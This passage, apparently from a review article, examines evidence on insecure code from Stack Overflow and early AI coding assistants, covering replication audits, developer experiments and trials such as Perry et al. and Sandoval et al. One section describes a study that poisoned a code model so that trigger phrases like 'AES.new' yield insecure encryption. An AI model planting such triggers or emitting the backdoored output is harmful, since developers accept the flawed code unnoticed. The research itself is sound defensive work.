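| C and C++ | 11,748 weak snippets | 30,254 weak snippets |
| C and C++, edited three or more times | 41.8% of weak snippets improved | 7.4% improved |
| C, C++ and Android | 91% of the posts that Dicos flagged were insecure | 11% were insecure |
| Python | 18.1% of questions had an insecure answer | 4.9% had one |
| JavaScript | No snippet was free of rule violations | Nine snippets were free of them |
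| Java cryptography, 2016 data | 687 insecure snippets that the researchers could trace | Nine of them fixed |
| Java cryptography, 2018 data | 16,343 labelled snippets | Eight would now have a different label |

In several rows, the researchers' tools changed along with the data, so the differences may not mean that C++ code on Stack Overflow got worse or that Python code got better.

### What changed in the C and C++ audit

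A snippet is "weak" if Cppcheck reports at least one weakness in it. Selvaraj and Uddin (2022) write in *Does Collaborative Editing Help Mitigate Security Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Shared IoT Code Examples?* that Zhang and colleagues checked 100 of these reports and judged 85 to be correct. The number of reports depends on the version of Cppcheck, and Zhang and colleagues did not say which one they used. Jallow and Bugiel tried 15 versions on the original answers and found that version 1.86 came closest to Zhang and colleagues' results. For their main results they used the newer version 2.13, reasoning that anyone who did the study later would have used a later version.

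That is a fair way to find out what a new study would have reported, but it mixes two causes. In an appendix to their paper, they separate the two causes by running both versions on both sets of data.

| Weak snippets found | Data from December 2018 | Data from June 2022 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cppcheck 1.86 | 16,533 | 20,450 | 24% |
| Cppcheck 2.13 | 24,699 | 30,254 | 22% |

With the version held fixed, the number of weak snippets rose by less than a quarter, while the number of all snippets with at least five lines rose by 29.5%. The share of weak snippets therefore fell slightly, from 3.4% to 3.2% when measured with the newer version. This contradicts Jallow and Bugiel's own conclusion that the forum now contains proportionally more vulnerable C and C++ code.

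The first cell of the table also differs from the 11,748 that Zhang and colleagues reported for the same data. They had used a program called Guesslang to remove snippets in other languages. Their version was no longer available and the current one mistook thousands of C and C++ answers for Java, so Jallow and Bugiel left this step out. The rise from 11,748 to 30,254 then breaks down as follows:

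- 4,785 more weak snippets after the change in method
- 8,166 more after the change of Cppcheck version
- 5,555 more after the change to newer data

The exact split depends on the order of the steps, but changes on the forum account for less than a third of the rise.

The apparent drop in improvements is even less likely to reflect a change on the forum. Zhang and colleagues counted 1,218 weak snippets that had fewer weaknesses after editing, compared with 221 in the repetition. Stack Overflow keeps old versions, so an edit that removed a weakness before 2018 is still in the 2022 data. Unless somebody put the weakness back, the snippet should count as improved both times. Most of the difference must therefore come from the tool or the method. Jallow and Bugiel give the share of improved snippets only for the newer Cppcheck, so nobody can say how much a typical C++ snippet benefits from editing.

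Their ranking of weakness types has a similar problem. CWE-758, which covers code that relies on behaviour the language doesn't define, rose from sixth place with 482 instances to second with 10,911. The original figure covers only the latest version of each snippet. The new one must also include earlier versions, because Jallow and Bugiel found only 7,679 instances of all types combined in the latest versions.

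Some posts do change over time. Cppcheck found three weaknesses in one C snippet from January 2013. Nobody had edited the snippet by 2018, but by July 2020 somebody had fixed two of them. Jallow and Bugiel found more than 350 cases in which a later edit had affected the original results, a small number compared with the 11,748 weak snippets in the original study.

### The detector, Python and JavaScript

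Hong and colleagues checked 1,388 of the posts that Dicos had flagged and judged 1,265 to be insecure, which gives a precision (the share of flagged posts that are actually insecure) of 91%. On the newer data, Jallow and Bugiel found only 194 insecure posts among 1,788 flagged, or 11%. They attribute the fall to changes in the forum's code over time.

Another result in their paper suggests a different cause for the loss of precision. When they ran the published Dicos code on the data that Hong and colleagues had used, it flagged 26,550 posts, more than twice the 12,458 in the original paper. The published code evidently doesn't behave like the program behind the original results. They had already repaired several bugs in it, some parts were incomplete, and the step that matches old snippets with new ones produced many false alarms. When they ran the same code on the newer data, the number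 of flagged posts rose by only 14%. They don't report checking the published code's alarms on the old data, which they would have needed to do to attribute the loss of precision to the forum.

The repeat audit again found similar rates for accepted answers (7.72%) and others (6.61%), but this adds little support to the original finding because nine out of ten alarms are false, so the rates mostly compare false alarms. Both rates are also higher than the 2.9% that the paper gives for all posts, so the three figures can't all be right.

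The Python study was the easiest to repeat, because its published code gave the original numbers on the original data. On newer data, the share of questions with an insecure answer fell from 18.1% to 4.9%, but this is weak evidence that Python advice has become safer until somebody explains other figures in the same repetition. The number of answers rose from 44,966 to 72,202, yet the number of snippets fell from 529,054 to 239,575, although the newer data should contain almost everything in the older set. Snippets flagged for code injection more than doubled, from 2,319 to 5,734, while the number of questions with an insecure answer fell from about 1,970 to about 590. Those questions would need to average around ten flagged snippets each.

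The JavaScript result matters least for security. Campos and colleagues ran ESLint, a program that checks code against a list of rules, on 336,643 snippets from accepted answers and found that every one broke at least one rule. Most violations (82.9%) were about style, such as a missing semicolon. They also counted code that ESLint couldn't read, which was the only problem in 45.5% of the snippets. A repeat of the audit four years later found nine clean snippets, which disproves the claim that every snippet broke a rule but little else.

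### Why the Java cryptography results held

For the two Java studies, Jallow and Bugiel couldn't rerun the original analyses because the classifiers were unavailable and JavaBaker, the tool that identified security libraries, no longer worked. Instead, they tracked later changes to the labelled snippets. For the 2016 data, they found the original posts for 2,370 snippets, including 687 that Fischer and colleagues had labelled insecure. Two researchers read every edit up to September 2023 and agreed almost perfectly on what each edit did.

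Most edits were cosmetic, such as a new variable name or tidier formatting. In seven years, users had fixed nine of the 687 insecure snippets, or 1.3%. The second study had labelled 16,343 snippets in 2018, and by 2023 the label would have been different for eight of them. This method doesn't depend on any scanner's version, so it is much better evidence about the forum than the C++ and Dicos comparisons. Jallow and Bugiel suggest that few users know enough about cryptography to spot and correct these mistakes.

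The results held only in that the old posts had not changed. Users had added 24,767 answers on Java or Android cryptography since the first study, almost doubling the total, and nobody has labelled them. Jallow and Bugiel expect the number of vulnerable snippets has grown but can't say whether the share of snippets that are vulnerable has.

They also left out studies in which people had labelled the code by hand, since new reviewers might judge the same snippet differently. This excluded the audits by Chen and by Meng, so the most careful comparison of scores and ticks was not repeated. They did not repeat any of the nine studies that involved developers either. Surveys would be fairly easy to run again, but experiments in which developers solve tasks with help from the forum would be harder, because both the participants and the posts would be different.

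### Models trained on an old copy of the forum

Stack Overflow's owner has released copies of the whole site every three months, and a model can learn only from the copies its developer used. Jallow and Bugiel tested no models, so applying their results to training is an inference. The most obvious risk is that a model learns the flawed version of a snippet that was later corrected. Hong and colleagues describe an answer from September 2008 whose security problem came up in the comments only in June 2018, after which somebody revised the code. Any copy released between those dates contains the flawed code and no warning about it.

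A newer copy of the posts would include a correction only if someone had made one. Jallow and Bugiel found security-related comments on about 3.1 million posts, and only 98,139 of these (3%) also had an edit whose note mentioned security. Both counts are rough, because the classifier relies on keywords and most edits have no note. Still, it seems that many warnings never led to a change in the code. If a model's developer keeps the posts but leaves out the comments, the model would be trained on the code without the warning, however recent the copy. Selecting posts by score or accepted status would not help much either, if other security code resembles the Java answers that Chen and colleagues labelled.

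For Java cryptography, the age of the forum copy used to train a model may hardly matter. The 2023 version contained nearly all the insecure snippets in the 2016 version, as well as any in the 24,767 newer answers.

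## Experiments that changed which examples developers saw

Clone detection can't show what a developer would have written without the forum, so some researchers have controlled which sources developers could use. Yasemin Acar, Michelle Mazurek and colleagues did this with 54 Android developers in *You Get Where You're Looking for* (2016). Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) describe the same experiment in a magazine article, *How Internet Resources Might Be Helping You Develop Faster but Less Securely*.

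### The forum against the official documentation

The team first surveyed 295 developers with apps on Google Play. Most of those who had looked up certificates or encryption said they had solved the problem much like any other programming problem, and search engines and Stack Overflow were popular sources.

For the experiment, the team recruited people around Washington, D.C., and in two German university towns. Everyone had taken a course in Android development or had at least a year's experience, and had passed a short test. Most (89%) were students, and 14 worked or had recently worked as programmers. The researchers assigned them in rotation to four groups of 13 or 14, which could use:

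- only Stack Overflow
- only the official Android documentation
- only two books, *Pro Android 4* and *Android Security Internals*
- any website they liked, as well as the two books

All participants worked on the same half-finished app, which recorded how long its user spent at home, at work and elsewhere. They had 20 to 30 minutes for each of four tasks and were not asked to write secure code.

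| Task | A secure solution | An insecure solution |
|---|---|---|
| Connect over TLS to a server whose certificate has the wrong name on it | Make an exception for this one certificate | Accept any certificate |
| Let the developer's other apps use a service in this app | Check that the same developer signed both apps | Open the service to every app |
| Store the user's login name and password on the phone | Use storage that only this app can read | Use storage that other apps can read |
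| Make a button call customer support | Open the dialler, which needs no permission | Place the call directly, which needs one |

The last task is the least serious, since the insecure solution only asks for a permission that the app could do without.

Before the experiment, the researchers checked that every source contained a secure solution to every task. Afterwards, they counted a solution as working if it compiled and did what the task required, and two reviewers judged the security of the working solutions only. The last column of the next table combines both scores into a secure-pass rate, the share of all attempts that worked and showed none of the vulnerabilities tested for.

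| Source | Working solutions | Secure, out of those working | Secure-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 67% | 18 of 35 (51%) | 35% |
| Official documentation | 40% | 18 of 21 (86%) | 35% |
| Books | 66% | 27 of 37 (73%) | 48% |
| Free choice | 52% | 19 of 29 (66%) | 34% |

(The published 67% implies 13 people in the forum group, but the article elsewhere says 14. With 14, the forum's working rate would be 63% and its secure-pass rate 32%.)

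Forum users got significantly more code working than documentation users (p = 0.015), but significantly less of it was secure (p = 0.005). Their code was also less secure than the book group's (p = 0.01). The difference between the forum and free-choice groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

### What the forum added

The forum and documentation groups each produced 18 solutions that were both working and secure. The forum group also produced 17 working but insecure solutions, compared with 3 in the documentation group, which accounts for its 14 additional working solutions. The forum therefore seems to have helped people complete insecure solutions when they would otherwise have failed to finish. There is less evidence that it led people away from secure solutions they would have completed, though group totals can't show what any one person would have done.

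Acar and colleagues' observations are consistent with this. Participants with only the documentation or the books could often explain the secure solution correctly, and some wrote it out in rough form, but they couldn't turn it into working code. Participants who used the forum searched for the error message and usually found a snippet that made it go away. Some knew the snippet was insecure, including one who said "I know this is a very bad idea" and used it anyway.

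The participants opened 139 forum threads, of which 41 were relevant to the tasks and 20 contained code ready to copy. Ten of those 20 had only insecure code, and three of the ten discussed the security implications. A participant who copied the first code that worked therefore had a roughly even chance of copying something insecure. Similarly, about half of the forum group's working solutions were insecure.

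For nearly everyone in the free-choice group, official documentation made up 50 to 85% of the pages they visited, yet the group's results were closer to the forum group's. As time ran out, they often turned to Stack Overflow and pasted a snippet, so it influenced their code more than the documentation did.

The sample is small, so even if each solution is treated as independent, the true share of secure solutions could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 67% for the forum and from 65 to 95% for the documentation. The security scores also leave out tasks that participants failed. In the TLS task, 20 people mentioned security while they worked, and nine of them later gave up because the task seemed too hard or too long for a study. If careful people gave up more often in some groups than in others, the scores would misrepresent how careful each group was.

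The time limit probably made a ready-made snippet more attractive. Acar and colleagues argue that it fairly imitates a deadline, but a developer with more time might have got the documentation's solution to work. Participants may also have been less careful because nobody was going to use the app. One went ahead with an approach after remarking that you shouldn't use it "for a real app". Experience made little difference to security. The 14 professionals completed more of the four tasks than the other participants (2.8 on average, against 2.1), but the secure share of their working code was almost the same (69%, against 66%).

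### Examples that fit the task

Acar and colleagues recommended adding more secure code to the official documentation for developers to copy. Mindermann and Wagner tested a similar idea in *Usability and Security Effects of Code Examples on Crypto APIs* (2018). They built CryptoExamples, a website of short, complete and secure encryption examples, and asked 58 students to add encryption to a Java program. Students who used the site were 73% more effective, and their code contained significantly fewer possible vulnerabilities. This is good evidence that developers can use secure examples without giving up working code, at least when the examples cover the task.

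How closely an example matches the task appears to matter a great deal. In a later experiment, reported in *Fluid Intelligence Doesn't Matter!*, Mindermann and Wagner (2020) found that examples strongly affected every outcome they measured when their steps closely matched those of the solution. Participants' fluid intelligence, their ability to solve unfamiliar problems, had no effect, and neither did the choice of encryption library. Mindermann and Wagner conclude that abstract, generic examples don't help enough.

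This would explain why the documentation users in Acar's study struggled even though the documentation contained the secure solution. It also explains much of the appeal of forum code, because the person who asked the question had the same error as the reader. Developers will probably choose an unsafe example that fits their problem over a safe one that only illustrates the general principle.

### Warnings beside forum code

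In *Stack Overflow Considered Helpful!*, Fischer, Xiao and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to recognise insecure encryption and TLS code, then used it to add "nudges" to Stack Overflow pages while leaving the posted code in place. An insecure snippet came with a warning that explained the flaw and linked to safer code for the same purpose. If the reader copied the snippet anyway, the warning appeared again and the rest of the page blurred.

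Such a system needs safer code to link to, and the forum seems to have plenty. The network found a secure piece of code with the same purpose for 6,402 of 6,442 insecure pieces (99.4%), though that purpose can be as broad as creating an encryption key. When the team also required the two pieces of code to be very similar, the number with a match fell to 4,805 (about 75%).

The team tested the nudges on 27 people, mostly students. They had an hour for five tasks, with help from Stack Overflow, where 16 saw the modified pages and 11 saw the ordinary ones. Three tasks were about encryption (choosing a cipher, creating a key and creating the random starting value for each message). The other two were setting up TLS and writing a TrustManager that accepts only one server's certificate.

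With nudges, 85% of the keys were secure, compared with 40% without them. For the TrustManager, the rates were 77% and 33%. The cipher task left little room for improvement, since 82% of solutions were secure without nudges and 87% with them. For the starting value and the TLS setup, only 46% and 38% of the nudged group's solutions were secure, and these rates were not significantly better than the control group's.

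The paper gives p-values below 0.001 for keys and TrustManagers, which are hard to reconcile with groups this small. The percentages fit 11 secure keys out of 13 compared with 4 out of 10, and 10 secure TrustManagers out of 13 compared with 3 out of 9. The same kind of test on those counts gives p-values of about 0.03 and 0.04. The nudges probably helped, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. The nudges had no significant effect on how much of the code worked.

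In the copy logs, both groups copied about one insecure snippet for every four secure ones, so the warnings did not stop people from copying insecure code. But the nudged group tended not to paste the insecure snippets they had copied. Fischer and colleagues credit the reminder that appeared when people copied a snippet, though they never tested it separately. The links to safer code got only 22 clicks and led to four pastes.

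In the TLS task, every insecure solution in the nudged group came from a snippet that the page had clearly marked as insecure. In the starting-value task, four participants used code that the system had wrongly recommended as safe. The others with insecure solutions had combined two safe snippets incorrectly, a mistake that labelling each snippet correctly would not have prevented. They took the line that creates the starting value from one snippet and filled it with an empty array from the other, so the value wasn't random.

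### Moving safe code up the search results

Acar's free-choice participants began every attempt with a Google search, so the order of the results affects which examples developers find. Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags (2021), in *The Effect of Google Search on Software Security*, first measured how Google ranked secure and insecure code. They asked 192 GitHub users to search for help with the three encryption tasks from the 2019 experiment and collected 274 different queries and 3,800 results.

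The team had security labels only for Stack Overflow pages, each classed by its top answer. About 7% of the results led to an insecure Stack Overflow page and 3% to a secure one. The team did not judge the other 90%, so the study doesn't measure the security of Google's results as a whole. A search had a 22.8% chance of returning exactly one insecure Stack Overflow page in its top three results, compared with 9.2% for a secure one. The top three results received 79% of the clicks.

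Part of this imbalance comes from the forum itself, where 55% of the pages on these tasks were insecure. Google's ranking increased it somewhat, since about 70% of the labelled pages in its top ten were insecure. Google's order also closely matched the order of the answers' scores, which the audits found to be a poor guide to security.

In the second part of the study, 218 GitHub users wrote Java code for the same tasks. They were randomly split into 100 who used ordinary Google results and 118 who used a version that ranked insecure forum pages lower and secure ones higher. Pages with complete examples moved up the most. A complete example shows, for instance, how to create a random key, which many secure snippets assume the reader already has.

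Insecure pages made up 17% of the labelled results that participants in the re-ranked group saw, compared with 69% in the control group. These pages received about a third of the re-ranked group's clicks on labelled pages, compared with 84% in the control group.

The effect on the code was much smaller. People in the re-ranked group who searched more than the median averaged 1.9 secure solutions out of three, while everyone else in both groups averaged about 1.6. In the control group, frequent searchers did no better than the rest. Fischer and colleagues found that in the re-ranked group, security improved significantly with the number of searches, and they concluded from this that re-ranking helps developers write more secure code.

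That conclusion is plausible, but a difference between the two groups would be stronger evidence. Participants chose how often to search, so those who kept searching may have been more careful, or the re-ranked results may have influenced who kept searching. Overall, re-ranking made no significant difference to security, and the re-ranked group had fewer working solutions. The team attributed this to participants in that group who searched very little and submitted only one working solution. Since everyone worked on their own computer, some may also have used other sources.

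### Warnings from the library itself

Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018), in *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*, added security warnings to PyCrypto, a popular Python encryption library. A warning there, unlike one on a forum page, can reach a developer who types the insecure code from memory. When a program used a weak cipher, the program still ran, but the modified library printed a message with the file and line number, the risk, a few lines of safer code, and instructions for turning the warning off.

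The 53 participants were more experienced than those in the other experiments. Forty-eight were professionals, and on average they had been developing software for almost 16 years. Their two tasks were to encrypt a text and to create a key and store it safely. Unlike Acar's participants, they had a reason to think about security, because the instructions asked them to imagine an app for volunteers who collect evidence in dangerous places and whose devices might be confiscated and hacked.

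With the modified library, 50.7% of solutions were secure, compared with 26.9% with the ordinary one. The most direct evidence comes from cases where insecure code triggered the warning, or would have triggered it in the modified library. Developers fixed the code in 8 of 11 cases with the warning and 1 of 22 without it (p < 0.01). Similar shares of solutions worked, 86% with the modified library and 90% with the ordinary one.

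Of the 115 people who started with the modified library, 90 left before finishing, as did 34 of the 62 who started with the ordinary one. Only five of the 90 had seen a warning, so the warnings can't have driven most of them away. If we count those five as having left their code insecure, the success rate falls from 8 in 11 to 8 in 16, which is still far above 1 in 22.

Only three of the eight who fixed their code used the suggested lines unchanged. The other five switched to the recommended cipher, AES, but in a different safe mode, and two of them seemed to have trouble fitting the suggestion into their program. The warning also applied to only 24 of the 44 insecure solutions. It would not have caught a constant starting value, for example.

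*Listen to Developers* (2020), a follow-up study on warnings in encryption libraries, notes that earlier warning designs relied on research into ordinary computer users and on security experts' opinions, without considering what developers wanted.

### Whether safe examples help as much as unsafe ones harm

The experiments measured security in different ways, but most of the results can be converted into odds, the number of secure solutions for each insecure one. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds were twice as high in the first group as in the second.

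| Experiment | Comparison | Odds ratio for secure code |
|---|---|---|
| Acar and colleagues | Official documentation against forum | 5.7 |
| Acar and colleagues | Books against forum | 2.6 |
| Fischer and colleagues (2019) | Forum with nudges against ordinary forum | 2.5 to 3.7, depending on the statistical model |
| Fischer and colleagues (2021) | Re-ranked against ordinary Google results | 1.1, not significant |
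| Gorski and colleagues | Warning against no warning, for code that the warning covers | 56 |

The ratio of 56 is the least stable of these, because only one developer in the control group fixed the flaw. If two had fixed it, the ratio would have been 27.

When the task stays the same, changing the examples or the advice that comes with them can change how secure developers' code is. The size of the effect seems to depend on when developers see the safer option. It was largest when a warning about the developer's own code came with a replacement, and smallest when safe pages only moved up in the search results. This ranking is tentative because the studies used different tasks and participants. Acar's comparison changed the explanations as well as the examples, since documentation, books and forum threads explain things differently.

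We don't yet know whether safe examples help as much as unsafe ones harm. To separate the two effects, an experiment needs a third group with no examples, and none of the comparisons in the table has one. Suppose Android developers with no source would write secure code in 70% of their working solutions. The forum group's 51% would then be 19 points worse and the documentation group's 86% would be 16 points better, so the harm and the help would be nearly equal. If developers with no source would reach 80%, harm from the forum would account for 29 of the 35 points between the two groups.

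The participants in the 2021 experiment who never searched are the closest thing to a third group. Their code was not significantly more or less secure than that of other participants, but they had chosen not to search. Perhaps they already knew what to do, though they were significantly less likely to produce working code.

### The same test for agents

In Acar's study, developers who used documentation couldn't turn the secure solution into working code in half an hour. A coding agent is less likely to have this problem. Forum posts may well keep the advantage of closely matching the problem being solved, because an agent that searches for an error message will, like a developer, find the page where somebody posted it.

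Gorski's warning would reach any agent that runs its code, because the warning is part of the program's output. An agent whose search tool returns only the page's text would not see a warning that blurs the page in a browser.

Researchers could repeat Acar's experiment on agents by giving one agent the four Android tasks many times, with only Stack Overflow in some runs, only the official documentation in others, and neither in the rest. They would score working code and secure code separately. Comparing the results for each source with the runs that had neither would show how much of any difference arose because the documentation helped and how much because the forum did harm.

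## Interviews, surveys and trials on trust in examples and in AI-written code

The participants in these experiments worked on tasks that someone else had set. In *A Qualitative Investigation of Insecure Code Propagation from Online Forums*, Bai, Akgul and Mazurek (2019) studied why developers reuse unsafe code in their own projects by asking people whose projects appeared to contain it.

The researchers started with eight known mistakes in encryption code, looked for Stack Overflow answers that made them, and searched GitHub for projects with closely matching code. They then sent the projects' developers about 2,250 invitations to a study of code reuse, without mentioning security. About 6% (133 people) completed the survey, and 15 of them also gave an interview, in which the researchers explained the flaw in the developer's code.

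More than half of the survey participants (73) had the same flaw in their projects. A program that encrypts data with a password first turns the password into a key by repeating a calculation many times, which slows down an attacker guessing passwords. The researchers set the minimum at 1,000 repetitions, and one of the forum answers used 20. Encryption works with either number, so a developer can't detect the problem by running the program.

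### Why they used the code

None of the 15 interviewees said anyone had told them about the flaw before. Four said they hadn't known enough about security to judge the code. Eight said security had not been a priority, usually because they mainly wanted the program to work. Of the 12 who said they had consulted online forums for the project, only four had considered security when deciding whether to use the code. The other eight may not have known the code was unsafe, but they hadn't tried to find out.

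Most of the interviewees did not fix the flaw after learning about it. Eleven could describe a repair once they understood the problem, but only two made one. One deleted the repository, another closed his GitHub account, and the rest changed nothing. Seven said the flaw didn't matter in their project, for example because few people used the program. They may sometimes have been right, since two of the projects were coursework and one was for a job interview. Some developers in Verdi and colleagues' survey reasoned similarly, keeping vulnerable code because they expected nobody to reach it. But unless somebody writes this reasoning down, a coding agent that later works on the project will find the unsafe code without the reason it was kept.

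Some developers thought security was someone else's job. Five interviewees said they would need other people to review their code for security in future, and one suggested giving it to "some security department in the company". Nobody said such a review had taken place. In the survey, 80 of the 133 participants had worked on the project alone, so they had no teammate to check it.

Developers in companies have better reasons to rely on others. *Taking the Middle Path* (Lopez, Thun and colleagues, 2019) draws on interviews with engineers who were not security specialists. They often understood common vulnerabilities in principle, but they trusted the security frameworks that colleagues had set up and focused on security mainly when a business or legal requirement called for it. This can work well if the company's own library checks certificates properly, but it fails when a developer pastes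 in code that bypasses the library, as the empty TrustManager bypasses Android's own checks. Lopez and colleagues give no numbers, so it isn't clear how many engineers relied on others this way.

These reasons require different remedies. A warning can help a developer who doesn't know that a snippet is unsafe, but it does little for one who has decided to fix the flaw later. A developer who assumes that a colleague has checked the code needs to know whether anyone has.

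### What developers check, and what they change

In Bai and colleagues' survey, 104 people explained how they judge code from forums. Thirty looked at how well it was written or documented, 25 read it through to understand it, and 14 wrote tests. Twenty said they cared only whether it worked. Sixteen used feedback from the community, but only three of them mentioned comments, where a security warning is most likely to appear. The question was open-ended, so others may read comments but not have mentioned it.

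Wu, Wang and colleagues, in *How Do Developers Utilize Source Code from Stack Overflow?*, looked at the code itself. They examined 289 files from 182 open-source projects in which developers had linked to Stack Overflow, and sorted the 321 links by what the developer had taken from the post:

- 66 exact copies
- 32 copies with only cosmetic changes, such as new variable names
- 69 copies with changes to what the code did
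- 40 cases in which the developer wrote new code from the idea in the post
- 114 cases in which the developer took no code and cited the post for information

Wu and colleagues report that 44% of the files needed changes before the developer could use the code. This figure includes cosmetic changes, which may not have been necessary, and falls to 34% without them. Still, in about two-thirds of the cases where developers took code or an idea, they did more than paste it.

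Developers change a snippet to fit it into their project, which may require reading only part of it. A developer can rename every variable in an encryption routine without looking at the number of repetitions. Developers also choose between answers for reasons unrelated to security. One project took its code for generating unique identifiers from an answer with 37 votes, although the accepted answer had 1,290. The less popular code was shorter and faster but did not follow the official standard.

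The team also surveyed 453 developers, of whom 380 had reused code from question-and-answer sites. When asked why they sometimes write their own version instead, 65% said code has to suit its context, 44% that they did not understand the posted code, and 32% that its quality was too low. One respondent, asked how such sites could improve, wrote, "Let AI write code, we do code review."

### Where self-reports fall short

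Bai and colleagues contacted people whose projects contained code that matched a forum snippet. Of the 104 who told them how they judge forum code, 17 said they rarely or never copy it. A collaborator may have added the code, or the match may have been wrong, although the researchers checked the interviewees' matches by hand and found them correct. Some people may also have been embarrassed to admit copying. Two interviewees said in the survey that they had used no forums for the project, but said in the interview that they had.

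People also describe their general habits more favourably than their actions in a particular case. In the survey, 36 of the 43 open-source developers who looked up security code on Stack Overflow described some way of checking it. Only four of the 12 interviewees who had used forums for the flawed project had thought about security. The two groups were different and answered different questions, but the gap is a reason to be cautious about claims of careful checking.

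Even if the interviewees answered honestly, Bai and colleagues could not determine which habits lead to insecure code, because they had no comparison group of developers who had used forum code safely. Those developers might describe the same habits. The interviewees also gave their reasons just after learning that they had made a mistake, when people could be tempted to say "it wasn't important". Controlled trials avoid some of these problems because researchers can compare what people believe about their code with the code itself.

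### Two trials of early AI assistants

Two trials from 2022 tested whether people write less secure code with an AI assistant. Both used versions of Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. Current models are far more capable, so the error rates are of historical interest, but the findings on how people handled the suggestions may still apply.

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people, mostly students, up to two hours for a series of short programming tasks. A random 33 could ask Codex for code in a separate window and copy the result, while the other 14 worked without it. Both groups could search the web. The researchers dropped a sixth task because its wording was too vague. For the other five, the secure-pass rates were:

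| Task | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files in one folder only (Python) | 6% | 21% |
| Add a record to a database (JavaScript) | 24% | 43% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 0% | 7% |

Perry and colleagues conclude that people with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code, but their evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests, although its direction is consistent. After adjusting for experience and pooling all five tasks, they found that the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure solution, with a p-value of 0.056. The clearest single result was for encryption (p = 0.018 after the same adjustment). This missed the threshold of 0.01 that they used because making several comparisons raises the chance of a false positive.

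The database result also depends on which of two conflicting figures is right. According to the paper's text, 36% of solutions written with the assistant were open to SQL injection, against 7% of those written without it (p = 0.041). The results table gives 21% for the group without the assistant, and the same kind of test on that figure would give a p-value of about 0.3.

On every task, people with the assistant rated their solutions as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Within the assisted group, those with insecure solutions trusted the assistant more than those with secure ones. For message signing, average trust was 3.5 among those with insecure solutions, against 1.0 for the only assisted participant who solved the task securely.

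Some participants checked the assistant's code much as Acar's participants had checked forum code. One received a signing function that wouldn't run and worked out from the error message that a library was missing. This participant then wrote tests and submitted the code when it passed them, although it was insecure. Another wasn't sure about a requirement for the key and decided to test it later, adding "I'll trust my AI for now".

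Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Lost at C*. They asked students to write 11 functions for a shopping-list program in C, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves and small mistakes can become vulnerabilities. The students had two weeks and could use the web. Half of the 58 who completed code for analysis had an assistant that suggested short completions as they typed.

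The researchers tested whether they could rule out that the assistant added more than 10% to the number of severe flaws per line, not whether it made the code worse at all. They could rule this out for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but the result for functions that also passed the basic tests narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.06). The researchers write in the abstract that the result indicates that such assistants introduce no new security risks, which is a broader claim than the test supports.

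The assistant looks worse by other measures. The assisted students' functions contained an average of 2.21 severe flaws each, compared with 2.09 for the other students. The assisted students also completed more functions that compiled (204 against 139), so their code had more severe flaws in total (451 against 290). Finishing more of the program is an advantage, but it also gives an attacker more places to look.

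The two trials disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Perry and colleagues found the largest problems in encryption and signing, where an assistant's choice of cipher or library, made in a single line, can decide whether the whole solution is secure. In Sandoval and colleagues' program, a mistake is possible in almost every line that handles memory. Students in the assisted group wrote 60% of the code themselves and introduced 63% of the flaws. Results were also mixed on the one C task in the Perry trial, where assisted participants produced fully secure code slightly more often (21%, against 14%), partly by solving easier versions of the task, such as leaving out the commas.

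The assistants also worked differently. Codex could write a whole function on request for Perry's participants, while Sandoval's students got at most a few lines at a time, inside code they were already writing. The students still accepted many of the assistant's mistakes. The researchers traced a common memory error in 24 assisted students' programs, and in 17 of them it first appeared in one of the assistant's suggestions.

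### Whether developers notice insecure suggestions

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh et al., 2023) compared the two kinds of assistant directly. It began with a survey of 238 people, about 90% of them students. Half said they often or always trusted tools that complete code as the user types, but only 12% said so of tools that write code from a description. Most explained their trust or distrust by whether the code worked. Only three people gave security as a reason for distrusting either kind.

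The team then invited 30 professional developers from three companies to a lab. Ten had a completion tool, ten had a tool that wrote code from a description, and ten had neither. Without telling the participants, the researchers had poisoned the model behind both tools by training it on insecure examples so that certain ordinary phrases would trigger unsafe code. For example, a request that mentioned `AES.new` produced encryption in the weak ECB mode with a fixed key. The table gives the share of developers whose code had each flaw.

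| Flaw in the finished code | Code from a description | Completion | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 100% | 80% | 44% |
| Weak encryption mode | 80% | 30% | 11% |
| SQL injection | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Injection of system commands | 70% | 50% | 20% |

Nearly all the flaws in the first column came from the tool's suggestions. Most developers in this group typed a short request, skimmed the code and checked that it gave the right output. Developers with the completion tool usually searched the web first and pasted what they found, which left the tool little to suggest. One of them had chosen a safe encryption mode, but after an unrelated error he accepted the tool's suggestion of ECB, which is unsafe. Without any tool, nine in ten developers left the database open to SQL injection, so poisoned suggestions could hardly have made that result worse.

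Twelve of the developers worked in security, and they did not do better overall. Each person's code could have a flaw in four places, and adding up the individual results gives flaws in 34 of 48 places for the security specialists and 40 of 70 for everyone else. With the tool that wrote code from a description, the specialists did somewhat better, with flaws in 12 of 16 places against 22 of 24. One of them added a filter against command injection, which the researchers counted as secure. The filter in the published code rejects only two special characters, so an attacker could probably still inject a command using a different character.

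The trial shows that developers rarely catch unsafe suggestions when a tool offers them repeatedly. It doesn't measure how much risk an ordinary assistant adds, because no group used an unpoisoned version of the same model.

Professionals say they are more careful than this. For *Using AI Assistants in Software Development*, Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues (2024) interviewed 27 software professionals between July 2023 and March 2024 and analysed 190 Reddit posts and comments. The interviewees generally mistrusted the security of AI suggestions and said they checked them much as they would check a person's code. They also used assistants for security-critical work, such as writing code and looking for vulnerabilities, and often asked an assistant where they would once have used Google or Stack Overflow.

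Both findings can be true, since a developer may distrust a tool in general and still accept a particular piece of its code once it runs. The two samples also differ. Klemmer and colleagues recruited only people who already used AI assistants and dealt with security at least sometimes, and on average the interviewees were very confident in their secure-coding skills. Checking AI code as carefully as a person's code gives little protection if the developer judges a person's code mainly by whether it works.

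### Approving an agent's changes

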